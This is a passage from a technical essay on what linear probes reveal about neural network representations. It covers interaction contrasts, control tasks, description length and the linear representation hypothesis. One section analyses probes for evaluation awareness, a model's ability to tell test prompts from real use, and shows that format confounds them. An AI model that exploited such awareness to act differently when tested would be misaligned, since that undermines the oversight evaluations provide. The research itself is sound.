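| None | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.28 |
| Along w | (2.75, 2.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Orthogonal to w | (5, −1) | (3, −3) | 0 | 0.28 |

The score exactly recovers the interaction of 1.5 along w. On the probability scale, the same interaction is 0.60, and we can't tell from that number alone how much comes from the encoder and how much from the sigmoid.

The orthogonal interaction is four times as long as the one along w, and it changes neither contrast. In practice, the contrasts miss interactions in most directions, because a 768-dimensional representation has 767 independent directions orthogonal to w. A randomly oriented vector in that space typically has only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its length along any given direction. A contrast near zero is therefore evidence of additivity along w but provides almost no information about the rest of the representation.

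A researcher can also compute the length of the vector in brackets, which includes every direction, and compare it with the lengths of h_A − h₀ and h_B − h₀. Bertolini and colleagues do something similar for attributions. They treat each component of an embedding as a separate output, compute a map of input importance for each and then combine the maps, so they don't need to choose a downstream task. The result isn't tied to a particular property, so it can show that two edits interact strongly somewhere in the representation, but not whether the interaction concerns sentiment, grammar or sentence length.

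### Why a nonlinear head confuses the question

A network's later layers do not usually respond in proportion to a probe score. Suppose a later neuron computes relu(s − 5), where s is the same weighted sum that the probe computes. An edit that raises s from 1 to 4 leaves the neuron's output at 0, while one that raises s from 4 to 7 increases it from 0 to 2. The probe score rises by 3 in both cases. That score measures the change in the representation, which does not determine how much the network's output changes.

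The same neuron can create an interaction or hide one. When the scores are 1, 4, 4 and 7, their contrast is zero, but the neuron outputs 0, 0, 0 and 2, which have a contrast of 2. When the scores are 1, 2, 2 and 4.5, their contrast is 1.5, but the neuron outputs 0 every time. Someone who looked only at the neuron's outputs would find an interaction in the first case, where the scores are additive, and miss the one that the encoder produced in the second.

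Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network leads to the same difficulty, since the extra layer can produce interactions itself. *StabilityArc* (2026), a model that predicts how mutations affect protein stability, deliberately uses a network this way. For a double mutation, it adds a correction from a separate two-layer network to an additive score. The network's inputs include the element-by-element product of the vectors for the two mutated sites and a number describing whether the sites are in contact. If the correction is zero, the model treats the two mutations as additive. This is a good design for prediction, and it is clear where the interaction enters. With an ordinary nonlinear probe, it is much harder to tell whether an interaction comes from the representation or from the probe.

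*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that predict properties of molecules and materials, shows how much a nonlinear read-out can do by itself. The experiment first removed from the representations everything that a linear regression could predict from chemical composition, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained. Ridge regression (a linear model with an L2 penalty) had an R² of about −0.003, no better than guessing the average, while gradient-boosted trees had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same vectors.

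According to the paper, nonlinear traces of composition survived the linear removal, and the trees reconstructed the target from them. Its recommendation of linear probes for this kind of test is sound. But the ridge result is close to automatic, because average atomic mass is a weighted sum of element fractions, and removing composition linearly leaves nothing for a linear model to find. The tree results also show that the information was still there. A linear read-out can't succeed through nonlinear computation of its own, but it misses any information that takes more than a weighted sum to recover.

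### What remains mixed inside the encoder

Even a nonzero contrast along w does not identify the mechanism. The encoder's attention, MLP blocks and normalisation can each make effects non-additive, and some of these interactions merely reflect rescaling. Suppose the vector for a text is (0, 4), each edit adds (3, 0), and the encoder's last step divides the vector by its length. A probe that reads the first coordinate gives 0 for the original, 3/5 = 0.6 for either edit alone and 6/√52 ≈ 0.83 for both, so the contrast is 0.83 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.37.

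In this example, the edits added up exactly until the final division, but a researcher might interpret the result as diminishing returns, as if a second compliment in a review counted for less than the first. Probing just before and just after a normalisation step can test whether the division is responsible, though the two positions may need separate probes, which raises the problems of comparison discussed below.

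The words that most affect a probe's prediction are also hard to guess from the text. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the predictions of probes for relations between entities back to individual tokens. When a prediction was correct, the token with the highest attribution was often a relevant word, such as "crosses". Across the data, however, attributions were only weakly aligned with the words most typical of each relation. An edit that seems to change only one property of a text may therefore change the probe's output for some other reason.

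### The probe's training data stay in the score

The direction w comes from labelled examples, so the score responds to whatever distinguished the classes in them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how much this can matter for probes of evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real user requests, which also differ in format.

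Devbunova separated the two factors with four sets of prompts: benchmark questions, user requests, user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a dialogue test. Logistic-regression probes read the last token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One probe trained on the usual contrast. The other trained on all four sets, so format no longer predicted the label. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

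| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The encoder is the same in both columns. When the probe is trained the usual way, changing the format of a deployment prompt raises the share classified as evaluation from 0% to 94.5%, while changing the context of a casual prompt has no effect. Training the probe on all four sets nearly reverses this pattern. The first probe almost never classified the same user requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the benchmark template, so it had picked up on the template rather than formal language in general.

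The contrast computed from these percentages is 4.3 percentage points for the first probe and −8.7 for the second, but it is hard to interpret because the percentages come from thresholded probe scores. A threshold distorts the scale even more than a sigmoid does, since a score can rise from −10 to −0.1 without changing the classification. The four sets of prompts also differ in more than format and context. The casual evaluation prompts come from a different dataset, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the dataset as well as the context. The experiment is strong evidence that the first probe detected format, but weaker evidence that the second detected evaluation.

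### Why scores from different probes are not on one scale

If an edit changes one probe's score by 3 and another's by 12, the second change may not be meaningfully larger. Dividing each change by its probe's ‖w‖ corrects for differences in penalty and training time, but not for the scale of the encoder's activations. If one encoder's activations are ten times as large as another's, an equivalent change will cover ten times the distance.

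A better unit is the ordinary variation among inputs of the same class. Run both probes on the same held-out reference texts, and compute the standard deviation of the scores separately for the positive class, s₊, and for the negative class, s₋. Then divide every change in score by

s = √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

If s is 1.5 for the first probe and 8 for the second, dividing by s turns the changes of 3 and 12 into 2.0 and 1.5, so the first is now larger. Multiplying a probe's weights by any positive number multiplies both the change and s by that number, so their ratio stays the same. Rescaling all the activations by the same factor also leaves the ratio unchanged if the weights compensate.

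Dividing all four scores by the same constant divides the interaction contrast by that constant, so it cannot create an interaction. Replacing the scores with percentile ranks could create one, because ranks are a nonlinear function of the score.

The reference texts have to be held out because a probe with more dimensions than training examples can give nearly the same score to every training example in a class. If s were computed on those examples, it would be close to zero and every effect would look very large. Both probes also need the same reference texts, because scores vary less across short, similar reviews than across a varied set, which makes the same edit look larger.

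*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which fits a logistic probe at every layer to detect errors in reasoning, standardises the inputs to each probe. It subtracts the training mean of each activation coordinate i and divides by its training standard deviation, σᵢ. The probe is still linear in h, with effective weights wᵢ/σᵢ, but this does not put the output scores of different probes on one scale. A researcher also has to use the same training means and deviations for edited texts. Standardising the original and edited texts separately would give both groups a mean of zero and remove the average effect of the edit.

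### A common unit does not make two directions the same

Two probes for the same property may also point in different directions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this with difference-of-means directions for evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment, or ordinary use, and put the same task text in each. Each pairing of an evaluation framing with a deployment framing gives one direction, so each model has 36.

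Directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Directions at that angle are clearly related, but the same edit can still raise the score along one and lower it along the other. For example, with unit weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.37, 0.93), an edit that moves the representation by (1, −1) raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second by 0.56. Standardising can change the size of these numbers but not their signs.

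Noël also measured how well each direction separated test prompts from real user requests, using the AUROC at the best layer. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so their units don't affect it. Even so, its correlation with model size was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 for three pairs of framings that shared an evaluation framing and differed only in the deployment framing. In Noël's breakdown of the variance in AUROC, the model accounted for 0.8%.

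The analysis of variance covers only four models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, so the 0.8% is a rough estimate. We can be more confident that adding framings improves comparisons between models more than adding test items does. Most of the remaining variation came from how particular models responded to particular framings, and more items cannot average that out. Noël estimates that the reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise from 0.018 to only 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited framings. Anyone comparing score changes across models should therefore build several probes per model from differently worded training prompts and report the spread.

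### Keeping one probe or refitting it

Suppose a researcher wants to know how fine-tuning changed a representation. She has a probe (w, b) from before fine-tuning and can fit a new one (w′, b′) afterwards. If h and h′ are the representations of the same text before and after, the difference between the new probe's score and the old one's is

f′(h′) − f(h) = w·(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)·h′ + (b′ − b)

The first term is what she measures if she keeps the old probe. The other two come from refitting it. From the total alone, she cannot tell whether the encoder or the read-out changed.

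If the old probe is kept after fine-tuning, a change in its score has a clear meaning: the representation has moved along a fixed direction. But the old probe can miss a property that is now encoded along a different direction. For example, a probe with weights w = (1, 0) gives the representation (2, 0) a score of 2. If fine-tuning rotates every representation by 90 degrees, this one becomes (0, 2). The old probe now gives 0, as if the property were gone, while a refitted probe with weights (0, 1) gives 2 again.

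Refitting has the opposite weakness, because it can hide changes in the representations. If fine-tuning adds 3 to every text's score along w, a refitted probe can offset the whole shift by adjusting its intercept b′, leaving the scores unchanged. If fine-tuning halves every representation, a refitted probe with a weak penalty can keep the scores the same by doubling its weights.

Whether to keep the probe or refit it depends on the comparison. Keeping it is reasonable between nearby checkpoints of one training run, because the coordinates probably still mean roughly the same thing. A sharp fall in the old probe's accuracy is a warning that this assumption has failed. Two encoders trained separately have no shared coordinates and may not even have the same number of dimensions, so the researcher has to refit. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate probe at each layer, which suited their purpose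 because they compared error rates, not scores.

The most informative way to compare two checkpoints is to run both probes on both sets of representations. If each probe works well only on its own checkpoint, the direction has moved. If both probes work well on both checkpoints but give different scores, the direction is the same and the representation has shifted or stretched along it. For interaction contrasts, researchers can use a separate probe for each encoder, as long as they use the same probe for all four terms of a contrast and standardise the results before comparing them.

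### Tests of additivity

Published experiments have tested whether effects add up, but most of them read something other than a linear probe. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, come closest to the design described here. They masked parts of an input, such as patches of an image, in every possible combination, and fitted a linear classifier at each layer to read the results. For a set S of parts, they computed

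I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_T)

where x_T is the input with only the parts in T left visible and v is the log-odds of the correct class. For a set of two parts this is the interaction contrast, with the fully masked input as the original and the two parts as the edits. The formula also extends to three or more. In most of the networks they studied, early and middle layers contained many interactions that the final output did not use, and later layers removed them.

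This is interesting evidence about how networks process information, but the read-out is not as innocent as it looks. With more than two classes, the log-odds of class c against all the others is

s_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(s_k)

The second term is nonlinear in h. For example, say three classes all start with a score of 0 and the first is correct. If A raises only the second class's score by 2 and B raises only the third's by 2, the scores are additive, but the contrast in the log-odds is 0.87. Cheng and colleagues used datasets with ten classes, so some of the interactions may have come from the read-out. Using the difference between two classes' scores would have avoided this. They also fitted a new classifier at each layer, so changes from layer to layer partly reflect changes in the classifiers.

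Other experiments measure the network's own output. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) placed small cues in a prompt, such as the choice between two animals in each slot of a list, and found that their effects on the logit of a language model's response were largely additive. *J-Miner* (2026) tests a weaker property, the direction of an effect. It uses a small logistic regression to predict whether deleting certain words should raise or lower a classifier's score, then compares the result of deleting them with that of deleting the same number of randomly chosen words. This can show whether the signs of contributions are right, but testing whether two effects add up requires deleting both together.

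Passigan and Kellis (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*, deleted things in pairs. Their read-out is a small nonlinear network rather than a linear probe. It has two linear layers with a smooth nonlinear function between them, and they trained it together with the encoder. The encoder is a graph neural network whose nodes are genes. In each of four rounds, every gene sends messages to its neighbours and updates its own vector. Given a desired change in gene activity, the model ranks the genes that might produce it if switched off.

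Passigan and Kellis measured how much a candidate gene's score responds to the requested change, then deleted messages and recorded how far that response fell. If deleting message a lowers it by D_a, deleting b lowers it by D_b and deleting both lowers it by D_ab, their relative interaction is

|D_ab − (D_a + D_b)| / (|D_a| + |D_b|)

If each message alone lowers the response by 1, a relative interaction of 0.1 means that deleting both lowers it by 1.8 or 2.2 instead of 2. They tested 26 candidates in nine cell lines that the models had not seen in training, deleting pairs of messages with strong attributions:

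| Round of messages | Median relative interaction |
|---|---|
| First | 0.007 |
| Second | 0.026 |
| Third | 0.051 |
| Fourth | 0.097 |

Most pairs were therefore close to additive, even in the last round. But 9% of the pairs in that round had a relative interaction above 0.5, so adding up the effects of single deletions would sometimes give a badly wrong answer. The interactions were positive about as often as negative, so averaging their signed values would have hidden them.

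The experiment changes only the position of the deleted messages and always measures the final score, so it does not show whether representations become less additive with depth. The architecture suggests another reason why deletions in later rounds would combine less additively. In the last round, only messages sent to the candidate gene can affect its score, so any two of them enter the same sum and pass through the same nonlinear steps. In earlier rounds, two deleted messages often go to different genes and have less opportunity to interact.

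Passigan and Kellis also checked whether layer normalisation caused the non-additivity. They replaced each normalisation step with its best linear approximation at the undeleted state and measured how far the effects of deletions still departed from a linear prediction. In the last round, this departure fell in eight of the nine cell lines, from 0.35 to 0.24 on average, but it more than doubled in the ninth, and the 95% interval for the average improvement just included zero. Normalisation probably contributes to the non-additivity in some cases, but it does not explain the rise with depth.

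## What does high probe accuracy show about a representation?

If a linear probe takes a language model's representation of each word and gives the correct part of speech 97% of the time on held-out text, that is good evidence that a weighted sum is enough to predict part of speech from the representation. It is weak evidence that the model learned to represent part of speech in training, because a probe on an untrained network may do almost as well. Part of the probe's accuracy may also come from what it learned from its own labelled examples.

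### What an untrained encoder already provides

Alain and Bengio's probes did well on a digit network with random weights, and Zhang and Bowman (2018) found much the same with text in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained LSTMs, networks that process a text word by word and update a running state, on tasks such as predicting the next word and translating English into German. They left one LSTM at its random starting weights. They then froze every LSTM and trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, and its "supertag", which describes how the word combines with its neighbours and has 1,327 possible values. The classifiers were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they were not linear probes.

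With all the labelled data, the untrained encoder was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on part of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, it fell below every trained encoder and even below a baseline that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag. The same reduction in data lowered the best trained encoder's accuracy by only 2 points on part of speech and 9 on supertags.

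Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained LSTM's state encoded nearby words in a scrambled form, so that a classifier with enough labels could memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To check, they trained classifiers to predict a neighbouring word from the state, choosing among about 1,000 moderately common words. The classifiers were more accurate with the untrained encoder than with any trained one. Training the encoder had made neighbouring words harder to recover, though it made tags easier to learn from few examples.

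An untrained baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the input and the architecture alone. Comparing against it only at full data can mislead. On part of speech, the 3-point gap at full data makes training look almost irrelevant, but the gap at 1% of the data shows that training mattered.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested the probe instead of the encoder by measuring how well it did on a task with no linguistic content. Their control task for part of speech gives each distinct word a random tag, drawn to match the real tag frequencies. The word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout the corpus.

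This differs from flipping a coin for each example, which leaves a probe at chance on held-out data. Here most held-out words also occur in the training text, so a probe that memorises a tag for each word can score well. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with about 40,000 training sentences:

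| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is hard to interpret, since the same probe can learn almost any table of words and tags. The linear probe's accuracy is easier to interpret, but that probe still learns 71% of an arbitrary table.

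The problem was worse when the probe had to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on a control task that attached each word at random to itself, the first word or the last word. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help the nonlinear probes. Shrinking the hidden layer helped much more.

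Selectivity is less useful for comparing representations. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy fell slightly, from 97.2% to 96.6%, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Control accuracy, which is part-of-speech accuracy minus selectivity, fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. The whole gain in selectivity therefore came from the control task, presumably because individual words are harder to identify from the second layer. These numbers don't show which layer represents part of speech better, and Hewitt and Liang leave that question open.

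*Probing via Prompting* (2022) directly tested the assumption behind control tasks, which is that only the probe can learn the random tags. If so, control accuracy should be about the same on any encoder. But it fell substantially on a model with random weights, for all three probing methods in the study. A probe has to identify the word from its vector before it can apply a memorised tag, which would explain the drop.

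*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is also unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal strategy for the control task is to memorise every word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which would not be enough for real tagging.

Despite these objections, selectivity is still useful for choosing between probes on a single representation, because they all have the same access to word identity. Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks in 2026, along with simple probes and baselines on random representations.

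### Counting bits instead of errors

Probes on Zhang and Bowman's encoders had similar accuracy when trained on many labels but very different accuracy when trained on few. Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, captures that difference in a single number. Barez and colleagues describe it as a change from testing whether a probe can extract a property to measuring how easily it can.

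Two people have the representations of the same 10,000 words, but only one of them knows which words are nouns. She wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. If half the words are nouns, sending the labels directly takes one bit each, or 10,000 bits.

She can do better by sending the first 100 labels directly. Both people then train the same probe on those 100, and she uses its predictions to compress the next 900. They retrain on all 1,000 before she sends the rest. A label to which the probe gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits, which is the logistic loss with a different logarithm. The description length is the total:

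L = Σᵢ −log₂ qᵢ

where each qᵢ comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

Suppose the probes on two encoders both use 0.2 bits per label on the last 9,000 words, so a test at full data would find no difference. On the middle 900, the first encoder's probe uses 0.3 bits per label and the second's uses 0.9. The totals are 100 + 270 + 1,800 = 2,170 bits for the first encoder and 100 + 810 + 1,800 = 2,710 bits for the second, which is higher because the second encoder's probe needs more examples to reach 0.2 bits per label.

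This measure also gives a worse score to a flexible probe that reaches high accuracy only by memorising, so it penalises complexity without a separate control task. The score still depends on the kind of probe and on how the researcher divides the data into blocks. To find out what training contributed, the researcher also has to compute the score for an untrained encoder.

### Can an encoder add information?

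*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also contains a more basic challenge to probing. It concerns mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone with unlimited computing power:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

As Alain and Bengio pointed out, a network's layers cannot add information about the input, so h contains at most as much information about Y as the text x does:

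I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

If the encoder also gives every text a different representation, one could in principle recover x from h, and the two sides are equal. A trained encoder, a random one and the raw text would then contain the same amount of information about part of speech. A researcher who estimated that amount with a powerful enough probe would learn about English but almost nothing about the encoder.

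The mathematics is correct, and Hewitt and Liang had already noted that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input. The dispute is over whether probing studies should measure mutual information.

Work by Xu and colleagues (2020) supplies a reply. They define usable information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions:

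I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in the family V can achieve when given h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without h. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h) is the ordinary mutual information between Y and h. If V is restricted, an encoder can increase this difference.

Suppose two inputs are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is positive when they match. The inputs determine the label, so the mutual information between them and the label is 1 bit. But the best logistic regression gives every input pair a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is zero. If the encoder appends the product of the two inputs as a third number, the mutual information is still 1 bit. A logistic regression can now put a large weight on the product and predict the label almost perfectly,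 so the usable information rises to 1 bit.

On this view, a probe is kept linear so that it measures how far the encoder has already done the computation that a weighted sum can't do. A decent argument for choosing linear probes over other families is that attention heads and MLP blocks begin by multiplying the representation by a matrix, so they can get a linearly decodable property in one step. The argument is limited because an MLP block then applies a nonlinear function and can therefore extract more than a linear probe can.

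Very flexible read-outs are also a problem, because a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model the researcher has in mind, according to a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues (cited by Barez and colleagues).

### What a failed linear probe shows

A linear probe can fail on a representation even when the network itself gets the right answer from it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, arithmetic that wraps around at 97 as a clock does at 12. They replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. In one run, this output network reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the probe recovered some information about the answer, but much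 less than the output network did.

A probe can also fail because of the researcher's choices. The Othello probes failed when the labels were "black" and "white" but succeeded when they were "mine" and "yours". The regularization penalty may also be too strong, the training set too small or the layer wrong. Barez and colleagues list concluding from low accuracy that the information is absent as an inappropriate use of probing.

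Research on syntax is a less extreme case. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning showed that a linear transformation of word vectors could recover the distances between words in a grammatical tree. Lee and colleagues explain that Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe so that it wouldn't learn to parse by itself. White and colleagues (2021) built a nonlinear version of this probe, which recovered the trees more accurately. The linear result was correct but understated how much syntax the vectors contained. Lee and colleagues cite this work to warn that researchers who test only linear methods can't rule out stronger nonlinear results.

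The obvious remedy is to train both kinds of probe and compare them. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) did this at every layer of 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in six languages. The probes predicted each word's inflection (such as past tense or plural) and its lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share.

In English, linear probes for inflection had an accuracy between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer, and probes with a hidden layer did no better. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, can draw much more complicated boundaries but scored only 0.65 to 0.90, so a more flexible classifier is not always more accurate.

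For lemmas, the accuracy of linear probes started between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers and declined in later ones, most steeply in DeBERTa-v3-Large, where it fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Li and Subramani conclude that later layers encode lemmas increasingly nonlinearly, but their evidence conflicts. They report in one place that nonlinear probes scored higher than linear ones, and in another that linear probes scored 0.2 to 0.5 higher.

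The comparison would be hard to interpret even without the conflict. The nonlinear probe passed the representation through 64 hidden units before choosing among thousands of lemmas, while the linear probe could use all of the representation's dimensions, up to 4,096. This nonlinear probe could not reproduce everything a linear one can do, so the difference in accuracy does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

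Li and Subramani also measured selectivity, which was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages and close to zero for lemmas. They take the result for lemmas as a sign that models store lemmas by memorisation. But a word's lemma rarely depends on context, so learning lemmas is much like the control task of learning an arbitrary label for each word, and one would expect selectivity near zero. The result shows how the probe solves the problem and is poor evidence about how the model stores words.

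### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often justify linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in this form in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, is refuted by known counterexamples. The weak version, that some features do, is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features they meant.

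Lee and colleagues propose a version that an experiment can test. Choose a model, a layer, a feature y, a distribution of inputs and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

E[loss(Wh + b, y)] ≤ ε

If the loss is the error rate, this means that a linear probe's accuracy is at least 1 − ε. High accuracy on held-out data is good evidence for such a claim, but only for the model, layer, feature and inputs tested. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from the claim that the network uses the feature, which requires an intervention to test. Barez and colleagues trace the same warning to Belinkov's 2022 review of probing, though papers still conflate the two claims.

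The narrow wording matters because results change with the data. Researchers reported that GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors. On a larger and more varied set of analogies, it solved fewer than 30%. A probe's accuracy can also fall on new kinds of data.

Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues in which a linear map took the representation of a country to that of its capital, but no such map worked for companies and their chief executives. The linear relations tended to be those whose two members often appeared together in the training data. This suggests that linear structure partly reflects what a model has seen often, though the evidence is correlational.

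Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems to me an accurate summary of the experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis will hold for the next feature a researcher probes for.

### Why linear read-outs might have to work

Saurez and colleagues argue that linear methods work because of the transformer's architecture. A transformer's output layer is linear, and so is the step in which an attention head copies a vector from one position to another. Suppose such a step extracts a feature from the representation h(c) of a context c by computing w·h(c), where w is the same for every context. If two contexts give the same result, their representations can differ only in directions orthogonal to w, so the result depends only on the component of h(c) along w. Saurez and colleagues call this the Invariant Subspace Necessity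 theorem.

The proof is sound, but it assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because the definition of a "communicable" feature already requires that a linear read-out can recover it. The theorem shows that such a feature has a fixed direction, but not why so many features of interest to people are linearly recoverable. It also doesn't cover every route in a transformer, since an MLP block can combine several directions nonlinearly.

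The experiment with division modulo 97 was meant to support the theory. Across random seeds, the linear probe succeeded when the network arranged the numbers in a circle and failed otherwise. This shows that the answer does not need to be linearly decodable in a network with a nonlinear output layer. If a network with an ordinary linear output layer gets the answers right, they must be linearly decodable at its last hidden layer, because the output layer is itself a linear read-out. This follows without an experiment, but it does not extend to earlier layers.

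An explanation is most needed for earlier layers. Lee and colleagues point out that the main theoretical results apply to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and they treat this mismatch as an open problem. In one broad study of features such as refusal and sycophancy, linear probes worked best at layer 15 of 28.

Saurez and colleagues also predict that a word's own vector gives the direction for its concept, so the vector for "France" should point the same way as the vector for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the vector for a class name was more similar to examples of its own class than to those of other classes in 91.5% of attention heads for countries and 86.0% for cartoon characters. This is decent evidence of shared directions, but it is much weaker than the prediction, which is that the vectors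 are proportional, not just more similar than the alternatives.

### Circles and sums of pairs

High accuracy from a linear probe does not show that a feature occupies a single direction. Lee and colleagues list studies from 2025 that found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a linear probe has one weight vector of length 1 for each day, pointing at that day. The correct day scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.62 and the rest score below zero. The probe identifies every day correctly, even though the representation is a circle in two dimensions.

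A linear probe can also fail on the same circle. A straight line divides a circle into two arcs, so a probe can separate the weekend from the working week. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because they don't form an arc, and it can classify at most five of the seven days correctly. The representation identifies the day equally well in both cases, but a researcher who tried only the second set of labels might conclude that it barely represents the day of the week.

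Other shapes are even harder for linear probes. Some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells, and no flat boundary can separate an inner shell from one that surrounds it.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) formalises the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that the representation h is a sum of vectors, one for each concept in the input. If the concepts are the numbers 2, 1 and 7, the sum is the same for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1, so nothing computed from h could recover their order.

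Their alternative is an older idea called a tensor product representation. Each item has a vector f and each position a vector r. Multiplying the two gives a table of numbers, f rᵀ, and the representation is the sum of the tables:

M = f₍₂₎ r₍first₎ᵀ + f₍₁₎ r₍second₎ᵀ + f₍₇₎ r₍third₎ᵀ

If a vector u has dot product 1 with r₍second₎ and 0 with the other position vectors, then Mu = f₍₁₎, the second item, because the other terms vanish. Multiplying by u is linear, so a linear probe can learn to do it.

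Zhang and McCoy fitted representations of this form to several models' vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The fit explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models, including Qwen3-8B. They then built linear probes for the subject, verb and object directly from the fitted vectors, and these performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

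The sentences all followed one template, and the fit leaves up to 40% of the variance in the language models unexplained, so the theory is far from established. Still, the experiment shows that a successful probe for "the subject is an actor" may depend on a system for combining words with grammatical roles. The probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the representation uses such a system or a separate direction for every combination.

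### How easily the classes separate

Probe accuracy can also stay high while the arrangement of the representations changes greatly. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate 256 nested true-or-false expressions step by step. For each step, they split the model's representations by whether the answer was true or false. They trained linear probes to distinguish the two groups and also measured the groups' manifold capacity, which requires no training.

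For two groups, manifold capacity is 2/N*, where N* is roughly the number of dimensions that a random projection must keep for the groups to remain linearly separable. If the groups differ only slightly along one direction and vary widely along a hundred others, a probe can find that direction and score perfectly. But most random projections would mix the groups, so the capacity is low.

Capacity for a step's answer rose sharply just before the model wrote that answer and then fell almost to a random baseline. It rose again, less sharply, when a later step needed the answer. Probe accuracy stayed above 90% while the model worked through the next two steps. Chun and colleagues found the same rise and fall in capacity in a task about eligibility rules written in ordinary prose.

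Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has retained an answer, and high capacity as a sign that the answer is ready for use. The distinction is helpful, but the measurements don't fully support the interpretation of capacity. Capacity depends on how well random projections separate the groups, and a trained network's weights are not random. A later layer could learn the one direction that separates the groups well, as the probe did, and read the answer along it even when capacity is low.

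## Do probe directions hold on new kinds of data?

The name "truth probe" is a hypothesis about what a classifier detects. The classifier may have learned some other difference between its two sets of training texts, as the evaluation-awareness probe did when it learned to detect format. Held-out examples from the same source share such differences, so high accuracy on them doesn't show which difference the probe uses. High selectivity doesn't show this either, because a probe that relies on text length or topic can still do much better on the real task than on a control task, whose random labels don't track those properties.

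Suppose an encoder produces two numbers. The first is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is +3 for a long statement and −3 for a short one. In the training set every true statement is long and every false one is short. The class means are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the difference-of-means direction is (2, 6). With a cut-off of zero, it gives these scores:

| Statement | Representation | Score |
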